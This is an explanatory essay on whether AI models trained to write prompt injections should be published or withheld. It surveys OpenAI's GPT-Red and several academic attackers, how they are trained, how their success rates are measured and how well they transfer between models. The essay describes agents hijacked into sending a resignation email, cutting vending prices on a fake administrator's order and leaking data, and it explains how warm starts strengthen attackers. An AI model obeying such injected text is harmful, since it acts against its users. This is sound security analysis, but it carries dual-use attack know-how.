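# Should AI models trained to hijack agents by prompt injection be published, shared or withheld?

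## What is a trained prompt-injection attacker, and what could be released of one?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows instructions in that text that conflict with what its developer or user intended. The attack can do the most damage through agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Since at least 2024, AI developers have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce models that write such text. An attacker model lets a developer find and repair weaknesses in an agent. It would also let a criminal exploit them, so its makers must decide whether to publish it, share it with chosen parties or withhold it.

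OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates a hijack that one such model devised against the company's own browser agent. A malicious email arrives in the user's inbox, sent by someone who needs only the user's address. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

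This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions, for instance to make a company's chatbot ignore its developer's rules. A direct attack usually harms the developer, while an indirect one often harms a user who has done nothing unusual.

### Why agents obey text they only read

Developers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data, so that a command typed into a web form is stored as text. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection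 as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection, and advises developers to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

Developers label the parts of a model's input, marking a web page as tool output and a request as the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models go by those labels. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. On injected text, the classifiers' readings matched the role the text imitated rather than its actual label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. That result alone is a correlation, but in another experiment, rewording attacks to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument reduced the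 success rate from 61% to 10%.

The main remedy inside the model is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by authority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI now ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then the application developer, the user, and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise. Wallace and colleagues also counted instructions unrelated to the task as not fitting, and assumed that no instruction in a web page or other tool output fits. They trained the model to ignore instructions in browsing results, and left other tools out of the training to test whether the model would ignore instructions from those too.

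The model learns the ranking from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained a small OpenAI model on such conflicts and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This gain is large, but the model's own developer measured it, and about 12% of the cases still failed.

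### How training produces an attacker

Each round of training begins with a scenario, such as an agent summarising unread mail, and a goal for the attacker model, such as getting the agent to forward a document. The attacker model writes an injection. The training program inserts it where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of an email, and runs the target agent. A check then determines whether the attack succeeded, which in this case means whether the agent forwarded the document. Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make behaviour that led to success more likely. After many rounds, the weights hold a general way of writing injections, which researchers call the attacker policy.

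Developers vary this loop. OpenAI's attacker for the browser agent can test a candidate attack in a simulator and read the target's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, before it commits to a final version. In *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's internal attacker model, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the targets alongside the attacker and rewarded the targets for resisting attacks and for finishing the user's task. They gave the attacker no reward for an attack that changed something a real adversary could not change.

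Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, write the goal of training as a formula. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,c,g)\in D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_{\phi}(\cdot\mid u,c,g)}\Big[\,r\big(M(u,\,c\oplus p),\,g\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of practice cases and $|D|$ is their number. Each case consists of the user's task $u$, the content $c$ that the target will read, and the attacker's goal $g$. Given a case, the attacker model $\pi_{\phi}$, with weights $\phi$, writes an injection $p$, and $c\oplus p$ is the content with that injection added. $M$ is the target together with its defences, and $M(u, c\oplus p)$ is what the target does. The reward $r$ is 1 if that fulfils $g$ and 0 if it does not. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the injections the model might write for the same case. Because $r$ is either 1 or 0, this average is the probability that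 a single attempt succeeds, and the whole expression is that probability averaged over the practice cases. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make it as large as possible.

The formula includes the target, so an attacker model learns the weaknesses of whatever target it trained against. Its makers have to measure its success against other targets, known as transfer. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses a similar objective and can add a second reward when the agent also completes the user's original task.

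Training is one of three ways to produce attacks, and each yields something different that could be released. A fixed list is a set of prewritten texts that do not adapt to a defence. A search procedure is a program that uses a language model to revise an injection repeatedly against one target, and it must make new queries for each case. A trained attacker model stores what it learned from earlier cases in its weights, so it can start on a new case with a good first guess. The methods overlap in practice. OpenAI's attackers also search, using the skill they learned, while Chen and colleagues in their main experiments train afresh on each pair of user task and attack goal, which makes their training behave much like a search.

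### What a success rate measures

Researchers report an attacker's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. ASR@k often matters more to criminals, because sending another email costs them almost nothing.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

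$$1-(1-0.01)^{k}$$

For 100 attempts this comes to about 63%, so a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 would more often than not let at least one through.

Success rates over repeated attacks rarely follow this curve in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's figures for a model from late 2025, against which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without added safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with two hundred, compared with practically 100% if those attempts were independent.

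Most of the gap probably comes from some test cases being harder than others. If every attempt succeeds on one of 100 cases and none succeeds on the other 99, ASR and ASR@100 are both 1%. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding on half the cases and no chance on the rest, ASR is still 1% but ASR@100 is 43%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this kind of pattern for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse. The chance that every attempt fails drops quickly with repetition on any single case, but more slowly when averaged over cases. Repeating near-copies of one failed attack also adds little, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes about cumulative rates.

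An attacker who learns from each failure can have the opposite effect. In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues gave a language model the same number of queries either as separate tries or in a sequence where it could see the target's responses. The model succeeded more often with the sequence, and the gap tended to grow with the number of queries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the simple formula may not describe adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against a particular defence.

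The name also covers several different quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a jailbreaking study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the rival had only one response. The GPT-Red paper counts a case as lost if at least one attack succeeds, but OpenAI's announcement of the same model, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts. Anthropic has allowed an attacker 100 attempts per environment and then reported the share of individual attacks that worked.

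Two figures for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show the consequences. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which attackers succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may well be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI's is a per-attempt average for direct attacks by an attacker whose output was used to train the model, while the other is cumulative over 15 attempts and covers indirect attacks.

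An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same kind of jailbreak at 96.0% when they counted answers without refusal words as successes, and at 2.7% when they asked a language model whether the answers were useful. Prompt injection is easier to judge when the goal is an action, because a program can check whether, for example, an email was sent.

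### What a developer could release

"Releasing the attacker" can mean handing over any of six things.

The least that could be released is the finding that a class of attack exists. OpenAI has announced, for example, that text imitating a target's own reasoning hijacked GPT-5.1 in more than 95% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in under 10%. Defenders can learn from this what to test, and attackers where to look, but both need to do further work to use it. The finding can't be taken back once it is published. Withholding it might not have kept it secret either, because Ye and colleagues discovered the same class of attack independently.

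Example attacks are ready to use. A defender can replay them against an agent or train on them, and a criminal can paste them into an email or vary them. Copies stay in circulation permanently, but they become less useful as developers fix their models. When the GPT-Red team replayed successful attacks against targets other than the one each was written for, many failed. The attacks worked more often on older models than on newer ones, so published examples mainly threaten people who are slow to update.

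Training environments are simulated inboxes, websites and files, with tasks and automatic checks. A recipient can use them to train a target to resist attacks or an attacker to succeed. Guo and colleagues published the tasks and grading code of IH-Challenge with an empty slot for the attack, and presented the release as help for defence research. OpenAI's own team later used those tasks in experiments that trained attackers and defenders together. A publisher cannot recall an environment once the public has downloaded it.

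Training code lets a recipient run the method if they also have a base model, computing power and a target to query. Yin and colleagues published their training code online, as did Chen and colleagues. Withholding code offers less protection when the paper describes the method well. For example, another team had not released the code for its search procedure, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the published specifications to compare it with their attacker.

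The weights are the trained attacker itself. Anyone who has them can run the model on private machines, as often as the hardware allows, without anyone monitoring the requests. They can also retrain it against a new target, so the weights stay useful for longer than any list of example attacks. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but neither step deletes the copies people already have.

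Query access leaves the weights with the developer. The recipient submits a scenario and receives an injection, or only a report on whether the agent under test was hijacked. The developer can check who is asking, keep records, refuse certain targets and close the account. This is the only one of the six options that a developer can withdraw, but the recipient keeps any injections already delivered and might use them to train a model that imitates the attacker.

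A developer can also share some of the benefit without releasing any of these. OpenAI trains its products against GPT-Red but keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys, so that adversaries can't get at its malicious skills. This gives OpenAI's customers a more robust model, but it doesn't give the makers of other agents a way to test them.

Each of the six artefacts is dual-use, meaning it can serve both defence and crime. The question for each artefact and set of recipients is whether release would prevent more harm, by helping defenders repair weaknesses that let agents be hijacked, than it would cause by enabling attacks that criminals could not otherwise have made as cheaply or as well. What release adds to criminals' means is called the marginal uplift. Both the harm prevented and the harm caused are measured against what would happen without the release. If an artefact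 cannot be recalled once released, the answer has to hold for as long as the artefact still works against agents in use.

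## Which strong attackers exist, and what have their makers released?

Researchers have described at least six attacker models trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI built two for its own use and has released neither. University researchers built the other four, one of them with Meta. They have published code for three and announced a wider release for the fourth.

### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

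OpenAI announced its first attacker in December 2025. Its target was the agent that clicks and types for the user in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The attacker had a simulator to practise in. It could also see the target's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI regards as an advantage over outside attackers. The company hopes that this access, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

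Earlier automated attackers had mostly caused simple failures, such as making an agent output a particular phrase or take one unauthorised action. OpenAI reports that its model could lead the browser agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also reports seeing attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In response, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

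OpenAI published no success rate for its attacker and no comparison with human testers, so it is hard to tell how strong the attacker is. The public evidence is one demonstration, the resignation email, which OpenAI selected. The company promised to share what it could with the wider community but did not discuss releasing the attacker.

OpenAI's attacker can read the hidden reasoning of the company's agents, which complicates the decision whether to release it. Releasing the weights would probably pass on some of what the attacker learned from that reasoning about how the agents fail. But a recipient could not read the reasoning of a live target, so the attacker might work less well outside OpenAI. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the attacker with and without this access.

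### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red followed in July 2026. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play alongside the models it attacked. As those models learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 products, and they call it the largest documented training run for safety. They give no figure in processor hours or dollars, so outsiders can only guess what a comparable attacker would cost.

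Smaller experiments show why the team used many targets. An attacker trained against one target that wasn't learning became good at hijacking it but did worse against others. When the single target was also learning, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against a varied group of targets pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. In a self-play run on direct injections, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever version of the target they faced.

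OpenAI wanted GPT-Red to be a general tool that its staff could use against any target. It practised on scenarios involving web searches, emails, calendars, software tools, code and images. The team also mixed in ordinary training to preserve its general skills, and found that it responded well to examples and broad advice about strategy. All of this would be just as useful to a criminal. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks on topics that included biological, chemical and cyber risks, so anyone who obtained its weights would get more than a prompt-injection tool.

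### How GPT-Red performed in tests

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It recreated scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect injections against AI agents. It then removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

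Part of that gap comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it wrote a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the people had. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models had the same number of queries, so its training clearly helped. But someone could have achieved some of the improvement without GPT-Red by letting an ordinary model test and revise its attacks.

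GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, because OpenAI built it before it began training its products against GPT-Red's precursors. (That training began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.) In the same exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, which was trained on its attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that these later runs left out a deployed model's safeguards, so real attackers would succeed less often. They also caution that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

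The second test used a live agent. Andon Labs, which assesses how well agents do real work, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office and put an agent called Vendy in charge of it. Vendy talks to customers over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the real machine with a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reports that it disclosed the flaws and that new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

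OpenAI presents the vending machine as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target, but GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely copied the live system, and it could watch which tools the simulated agent used. A criminal would have to build such a copy or practise on the live agent and risk being noticed. Still, GPT-Red moved from the copy to the real system without trouble, and a careful criminal would want to work the same way.

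In the third test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The test had ten tasks, none of them from GPT-Red's training. The attacker could choose which task to attempt next and use what it had learned from earlier attempts. GPT-5.5 worked under the same conditions, and the team ran each model three times. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. GPT-Red also had more successes for the same amount of generated text. With ten tasks and three runs, the size of its advantage is uncertain, but its lead on the harder tasks fits the results from the competition scenarios.

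Every target model that Wallace and colleagues name belongs to OpenAI. Vendy is another company's product, but they do not identify the model it runs on. They write that one style of GPT-Red's attacks works reliably on a wide range of models, but do not say whose. So there is no published measurement of how well GPT-Red would do against Claude, Gemini or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Without one, other developers cannot tell how much testing with GPT-Red would help them, and nobody can say how much releasing it would help a criminal who attacks their customers.

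According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that use images or at attacks that require a conversation with the target, which human attackers find easy. Wallace and colleagues say that it had less training on both and that they plan to add more. It has already produced at least one convincing image, a coffee-shop receipt with a false web address worked into it. A later version may not have these weaknesses, so they would be a poor reason to release this one. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asks it for variations.

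### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red. OpenAI says it wants to keep the skills it trained into the model away from adversaries. The magazine also reported that the company is confident GPT-Red is stronger than any copy someone else might build. The researchers had worked on it for more than a year with the resources of one of the world's richest companies. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told the magazine that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing".

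If he is right, withholding GPT-Red keeps it from both criminals and other developers, neither of whom could soon make an equivalent. If outsiders can make something nearly as strong with far less effort, withholding it protects less, because a release would add less to what criminals already have. OpenAI has not published evidence for its confidence, such as a comparison between GPT-Red and attackers that outsiders have trained.

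The GPT-Red paper has no ethics statement and does not discuss misuse or the release of code or weights. It describes the training in general terms and includes more than a dozen example attacks. For eight of them, Wallace and colleagues print GPT-5.6's response beside that of an older model that obeyed the attack. In a separate jailbreak example, they omit the target's answer because it was harmful. OpenAI has released findings and examples, but withheld the attacker, the code that trained it and any way for outsiders to query it. GPT-5.6's resistance to the examples is some reassurance for OpenAI customers who use that model, but it is little evidence of how much risk people face when they use another company's agent.

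### The attackers that researchers have published

The published attackers are much smaller. RL-Hammer started from a freely available model with 8 billion weights, PISmith from one with 4 billion, and AutoInject from one with 1.5 billion. Slingshot also started from a small open-weight model.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these attackers, RL-Hammer, in October 2025. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Meta trained it from one of Meta's Llama models and tested it on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a public set of indirect injection tests. Attackers trained against GPT-4o and GPT-5 succeeded against them 98% and 72% of the time, respectively. Without attack training, the same Llama model succeeded at most 3% of the time against any of the commercial models. The paper reports a success rate of at least 80% against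 every target, but its own results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

InjecAgent is an easy test for the attacker because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. Wen and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a more realistic test in which agents have a full set of tools for work such as banking and email. Attacks there succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effective maximum was well below 100%, because even when the researchers gave the agents the same malicious instructions as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%.

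Newer models have since replaced these targets, so the success rates are out of date, but the attacks' uneven transfer between models still matters for release. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1% of the time against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who downloads such an attacker may have to retrain it before it works against their chosen agent.

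RL-Hammer also often settled on one pattern of wording that worked for many goals. Wen and colleagues note that a user could then discard the attacker model and reuse the wording. Publishing one good example would then give readers much of the attacker's ability against that target model, at least until the target's developer trains it to resist the pattern.

Wen and colleagues' ethics statement is three sentences long. They say their main aim is to raise awareness of the threat, and they hope the work will lead to better safeguards and a way to check them. They do not discuss what criminals might do with the code or mention telling OpenAI, Google or Anthropic before publishing.

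AutoInject is the attacker from *Learning to Inject*, a paper by Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. On the full AgentDojo test of 949 cases, it succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best handwritten attack succeeded 24% of the time. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject reached 11% and the best handwritten attack under 2%. AutoInject could query the target up to 260 times per case, so these rates are closer to the share of cases where it eventually succeeds than to the chance that a single attempt works.

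Chen and colleagues also measured how much the training contributed. On AgentDojo's banking cases, they compared the full method with having the same small model write many attempts, without reinforcement learning or advice on which attempts looked promising. Against the weak model GPT-4.1-nano, the full method succeeded 98% of the time and the simpler approach 91%. Against GPT-5-nano, the figures were 37% and 17%. If this pattern holds for other targets, a trained attacker adds little against the weakest agents but considerably more against better ones.

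A single figure can mislead about how well AutoInject's attacks transfer to other models. In one set of tests, attacks it had developed against GPT-5-nano succeeded 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another set, which used different tasks and only eight of them, the rate on the same model was 55.8%.

Chen and colleagues discuss harm more fully than the other published teams. They accept that their work makes it easier to attack real agents, and write that a motivated adversary with modest computing power could plausibly extend it to live targets. But they argue that developers need automated attackers to find weaknesses that fixed tests miss. They also say that they ran everything on a public benchmark, and that the attack texts they release are tied to its tasks and are not exploits for particular products. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because the tests used commercial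 models and the team found a single nonsensical phrase that worked on 70 of the 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

PISmith is aimed at defences more than at particular products. Yin and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, tested it against eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions from a document, and compared it with seven other attack methods, including RL-Hammer. They report that PISmith consistently had the highest success rates, with ten candidate attacks per case. They trained it on cases from only one of the 13 sets, so some of what it learned must carry over to other tasks. It also performed strongly on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, where its targets included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

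Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot both resist an attacker that adapts to them and stay useful in normal work. They justify the research by arguing that many defences look strong only because nobody has attacked them seriously, which creates a false sense of security. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether attacks had succeeded on the 13 sets of tasks, which is less reliable than using a program to check whether an agent took a forbidden action.

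Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained Slingshot at Radboud University to talk to another agent that has tools, and to get that agent to use them in ways it would normally refuse. The agent's emails and files contain no injection, so *David vs. Goliath*, their paper, distinguishes this from indirect prompt injection. The attack is closer to direct prompt injection, with another AI system in place of the user. Slingshot could hold a conversation over several turns, but the attacks it learned were mostly short and read like instructions.

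Slingshot succeeded in 67% of attempts on the hardest tasks against a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker. On tasks that the attackers solved at all, training cut the expected number of attempts before the first success from 52.3 to 1.3. That drop may help a criminal more than the success rate alone suggests, because fifty failed attempts give a defender many chances to notice. Without further training, Slingshot also succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

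These figures cannot rank the four attackers. Three of the teams reported very different results against Meta-SecAlign, a family of open-weight models designed to resist prompt injection, but differences in the tests could easily account for the whole spread. RL-Hammer reached 99% on the 70-billion-weight version, but it had trained on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model, and the agent it attacked had only two tools. AutoInject reached 22% on the same 70-billion-weight model, which is seven successes in 32 cases chosen from AgentDojo's hardest. Slingshot reached 39% on the 8-billion-weight version without having trained on any Meta-SecAlign model.

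### What each team has released

The table lists what the makers of each attacker have made public. "Unconfirmed" marks a point that the paper's own release statement leaves open.

| Attacker | Paper | Code | Weights | Example attacks | Licence | Prior notice to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas attacker | None; blog post by OpenAI | Not released | Not released | One demonstration | None; no model or code to license | Not needed; OpenAI's own product |
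| GPT-Red | Wallace and colleagues | Not released | Withheld | More than a dozen in the paper | None; no model or code to license | OpenAI disclosed the vending-machine flaws; other named targets are its own |
| RL-Hammer | Wen and colleagues | Public | Unconfirmed | In the paper | Unconfirmed | Not stated in the ethics statement |
| AutoInject | Chen and colleagues | Public | Unconfirmed | In the paper | Non-commercial for code that uses Meta-SecAlign-70B; otherwise unconfirmed | Not stated in the disclosure paragraph |
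| PISmith | Yin and colleagues | Public | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Slingshot | Nellessen and Kachman | Release announced | Release announced | Release of test logs announced | Unconfirmed | Yes, according to the authors |

Slingshot comes closest to a full release. Nellessen and Kachman announce the release of the trained model, the code, the test logs and a set of 575 practice tasks with automatic checks. They say they communicated with model providers beforehand, but do not say in that statement which providers they contacted, how long they waited or whether anyone fixed anything. Those details would show whether the notice protected users.

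The missing weights matter less for AutoInject than for the other attackers, because Chen and colleagues mostly train afresh for each case and so have no single finished model to release. The code and the freely available starting model are most of what another person would need. The non-commercial condition on part of that code comes from Meta-SecAlign's licence. It is more likely to deter a company that wants to test its products than a criminal, who has little reason to respect it.

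Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, listed first and last on the RL-Hammer paper, also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, so the different choices at OpenAI and the universities do not come from two separate groups of people with different views on openness. RL-Hammer, which was done partly at Meta, published the code for an 8-billion-weight attacker. GPT-Red, done later at OpenAI, used a frontier model and far more computing power, and the company did not release the attacker. Both the power of the model and the policy of the employer changed between the two projects, so the record cannot show which of them explains the different release decisions.

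## Can outsiders build a strong attacker without a release?

OpenAI protects people more by withholding GPT-Red if the model is hard to copy. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review in July 2026 that nobody could easily use the published idea to train a super-attacker.

The strongest evidence against him so far is *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published in September by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University. They trained an attacker from a freely available model with 4 billion weights, which three of them had also used for PISmith. They queried their targets through public interfaces and could not see the models' weights or the probabilities behind their answers. The main targets were GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, two smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The attacker's ASR@10 was 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Attackers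 that the team trained for the same targets with the PISmith or RL-Hammer method alone scored 0%.

### Why the earlier methods scored zero

Reinforcement learning compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. If every attempt fails, all of them earn the same reward, and the attacker model has no reason to prefer one kind of injection to another. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Suppose that an untrained attacker has one chance in 100,000 of hijacking a robust agent. Over 15,000 independent attempts, the number in one of PISmith's training runs, the chance of seeing even one success is

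$$1-(1-0.00001)^{15{,}000}\approx 14\%$$

PISmith's designers built it to learn as much as possible from rare successes, but that doesn't help when there are none.

The remedy is a warm start, which means starting from a model that already succeeds sometimes. Yin and colleagues produced one by first training their attacker on easier targets. The result depended heavily on which easier targets they chose. With poor choices, the attacker's final ASR@10 was only 1.4% against Luna and 1.6% against Terra.

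The warm start did not have to be strong. When the successful attacker began training against Terra, it hijacked the model in only 1.9% of attempts on the practice tasks. A less prepared attacker had failed in all 1,800 attempts on the same tasks.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in *Heads of Security*, while testing a new defence that changes how much attention a model pays to untrusted text. They used RL-Hammer's method to train one attacker against a model with this defence and another against the same model with an older, weaker defence. The attacker trained against the older defence succeeded against the new one 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the attacker trained against the new one. They think this is probably because the attacker trained against the new defence had too few successes to learn from.

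The 0% for earlier methods also depends on the test. Yin and colleagues used AgentDyn, a set of 560 cases in which agents work through open-ended tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site for sharing code. On the simpler InjecAgent cases, an RL-Hammer attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained against Luna succeeded 36% of the time. They started from a different model with 8 billion weights, so the test may not explain the whole difference. Still, RL-Hammer has been public since October 2025 and can hijack Luna in an easy setting. The new work made such attacks succeed in a harder setting.

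### How well the attacker works on other models

Yin and colleagues next took the attacker they had trained against Terra and tested it on models it had not been trained against. The table shows its results on AgentDyn, with the two GPT-5.6 models from its training included for comparison.

| Target | Used in training? | Success per attempt | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
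| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | No | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | No | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The paper's main claim is that the attacker transfers to six models, with an ASR@10 between 21.8% and 95.4%. The six do not include Muse Spark 1.3, which the team tested separately, or GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family. The paper calls the six "frontier" models, but most are the lighter versions that companies offer alongside their best models.

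Even so, training made a large difference. Before training, the same 4-billion-weight model scored 0% on five of the six targets and 0.2% on Muse Spark 1.2. A standard handwritten attack worked on only one target, the Qwen model, in 3.6% of attempts. The Qwen model has a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks, but the trained attacker got through it in 87.1% of cases without having practised on it.

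Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that attackers carry over more easily from hard targets to easy ones than the other way round. Their attacker trained against Luna succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 1% of the time against Luna. If this holds generally, someone who trains an attacker against one robust commercial model could also use it against many weaker ones with little extra effort. But the Luna attacker succeeded at most 2% of the time against the two models that had the new defence.

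The AgentDyn totals somewhat overstate how well the attacker handles unfamiliar tasks, because they include the GitHub cases it trained on. Against Terra, its ASR@10 was 58.3% on GitHub, 45.0% on daily life and 31.7% on shopping. The gap was wider against GPT-6 Luna, with 80.0% on GitHub and 15.0% on shopping. On AgentDojo, which was not used in training, the attacker reached 29.9% against Terra. Results there also varied by type of task, with 17.7% on office tasks and 91.4% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

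The two success rates for Terra show how unevenly the successes fall. If each attempt had an independent 18.3% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.183)^{10}\approx 87\%$$

In the study, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases. The other 55% withstood all ten, so a criminal would gain little by repeating an attack on them. In the vulnerable cases, about 41% of attempts succeeded (18.3 divided by 45.0). Criminals can choose whom to attack and what to attempt, so once they know which situations are vulnerable, their success rate would be closer to 41% than to the 18.3% measured across all cases.

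### What the weights would add to the paper and the code

The team also trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its ASR@10 against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. With no further training, the attacker reached 73.9% against Muse Spark 1.3, up from 22.0% before the extra training, although Meta says the newer version resists prompt injection better.

Someone who downloaded the weights of such an attacker could use them as a warm start in the same way and skip the stage at which PISmith and RL-Hammer failed. A low success rate against a well-defended product is therefore poor evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The attacker's ASR@10 against GPT-5.6 Sol was only 7.3%. On the GitHub tasks, however, it hijacked Sol in 7.9% of attempts, which is higher than the 1.9% it started from against Terra before further training raised that rate to 45.0%. Yin and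 colleagues think further training against Sol could work, but they could not afford to try it, so nobody knows how far it would get.

Example attacks don't offer the same starting point. Chen and colleagues tested five variants of the nonsensical phrase that AutoInject found. Each worked on 21 to 53 of AgentDojo's 949 cases with GPT-4o-mini, but on at most six with the newer GPT-5-nano.

Public code weakens the case for treating the weights as especially sensitive, and Yin and colleagues say theirs is available. The paper also describes the method in detail and prints sample attacks, and anyone can download the starting model. A competent reader could probably use these to produce a similar warm start, so the weights would mainly save that reader time and money.

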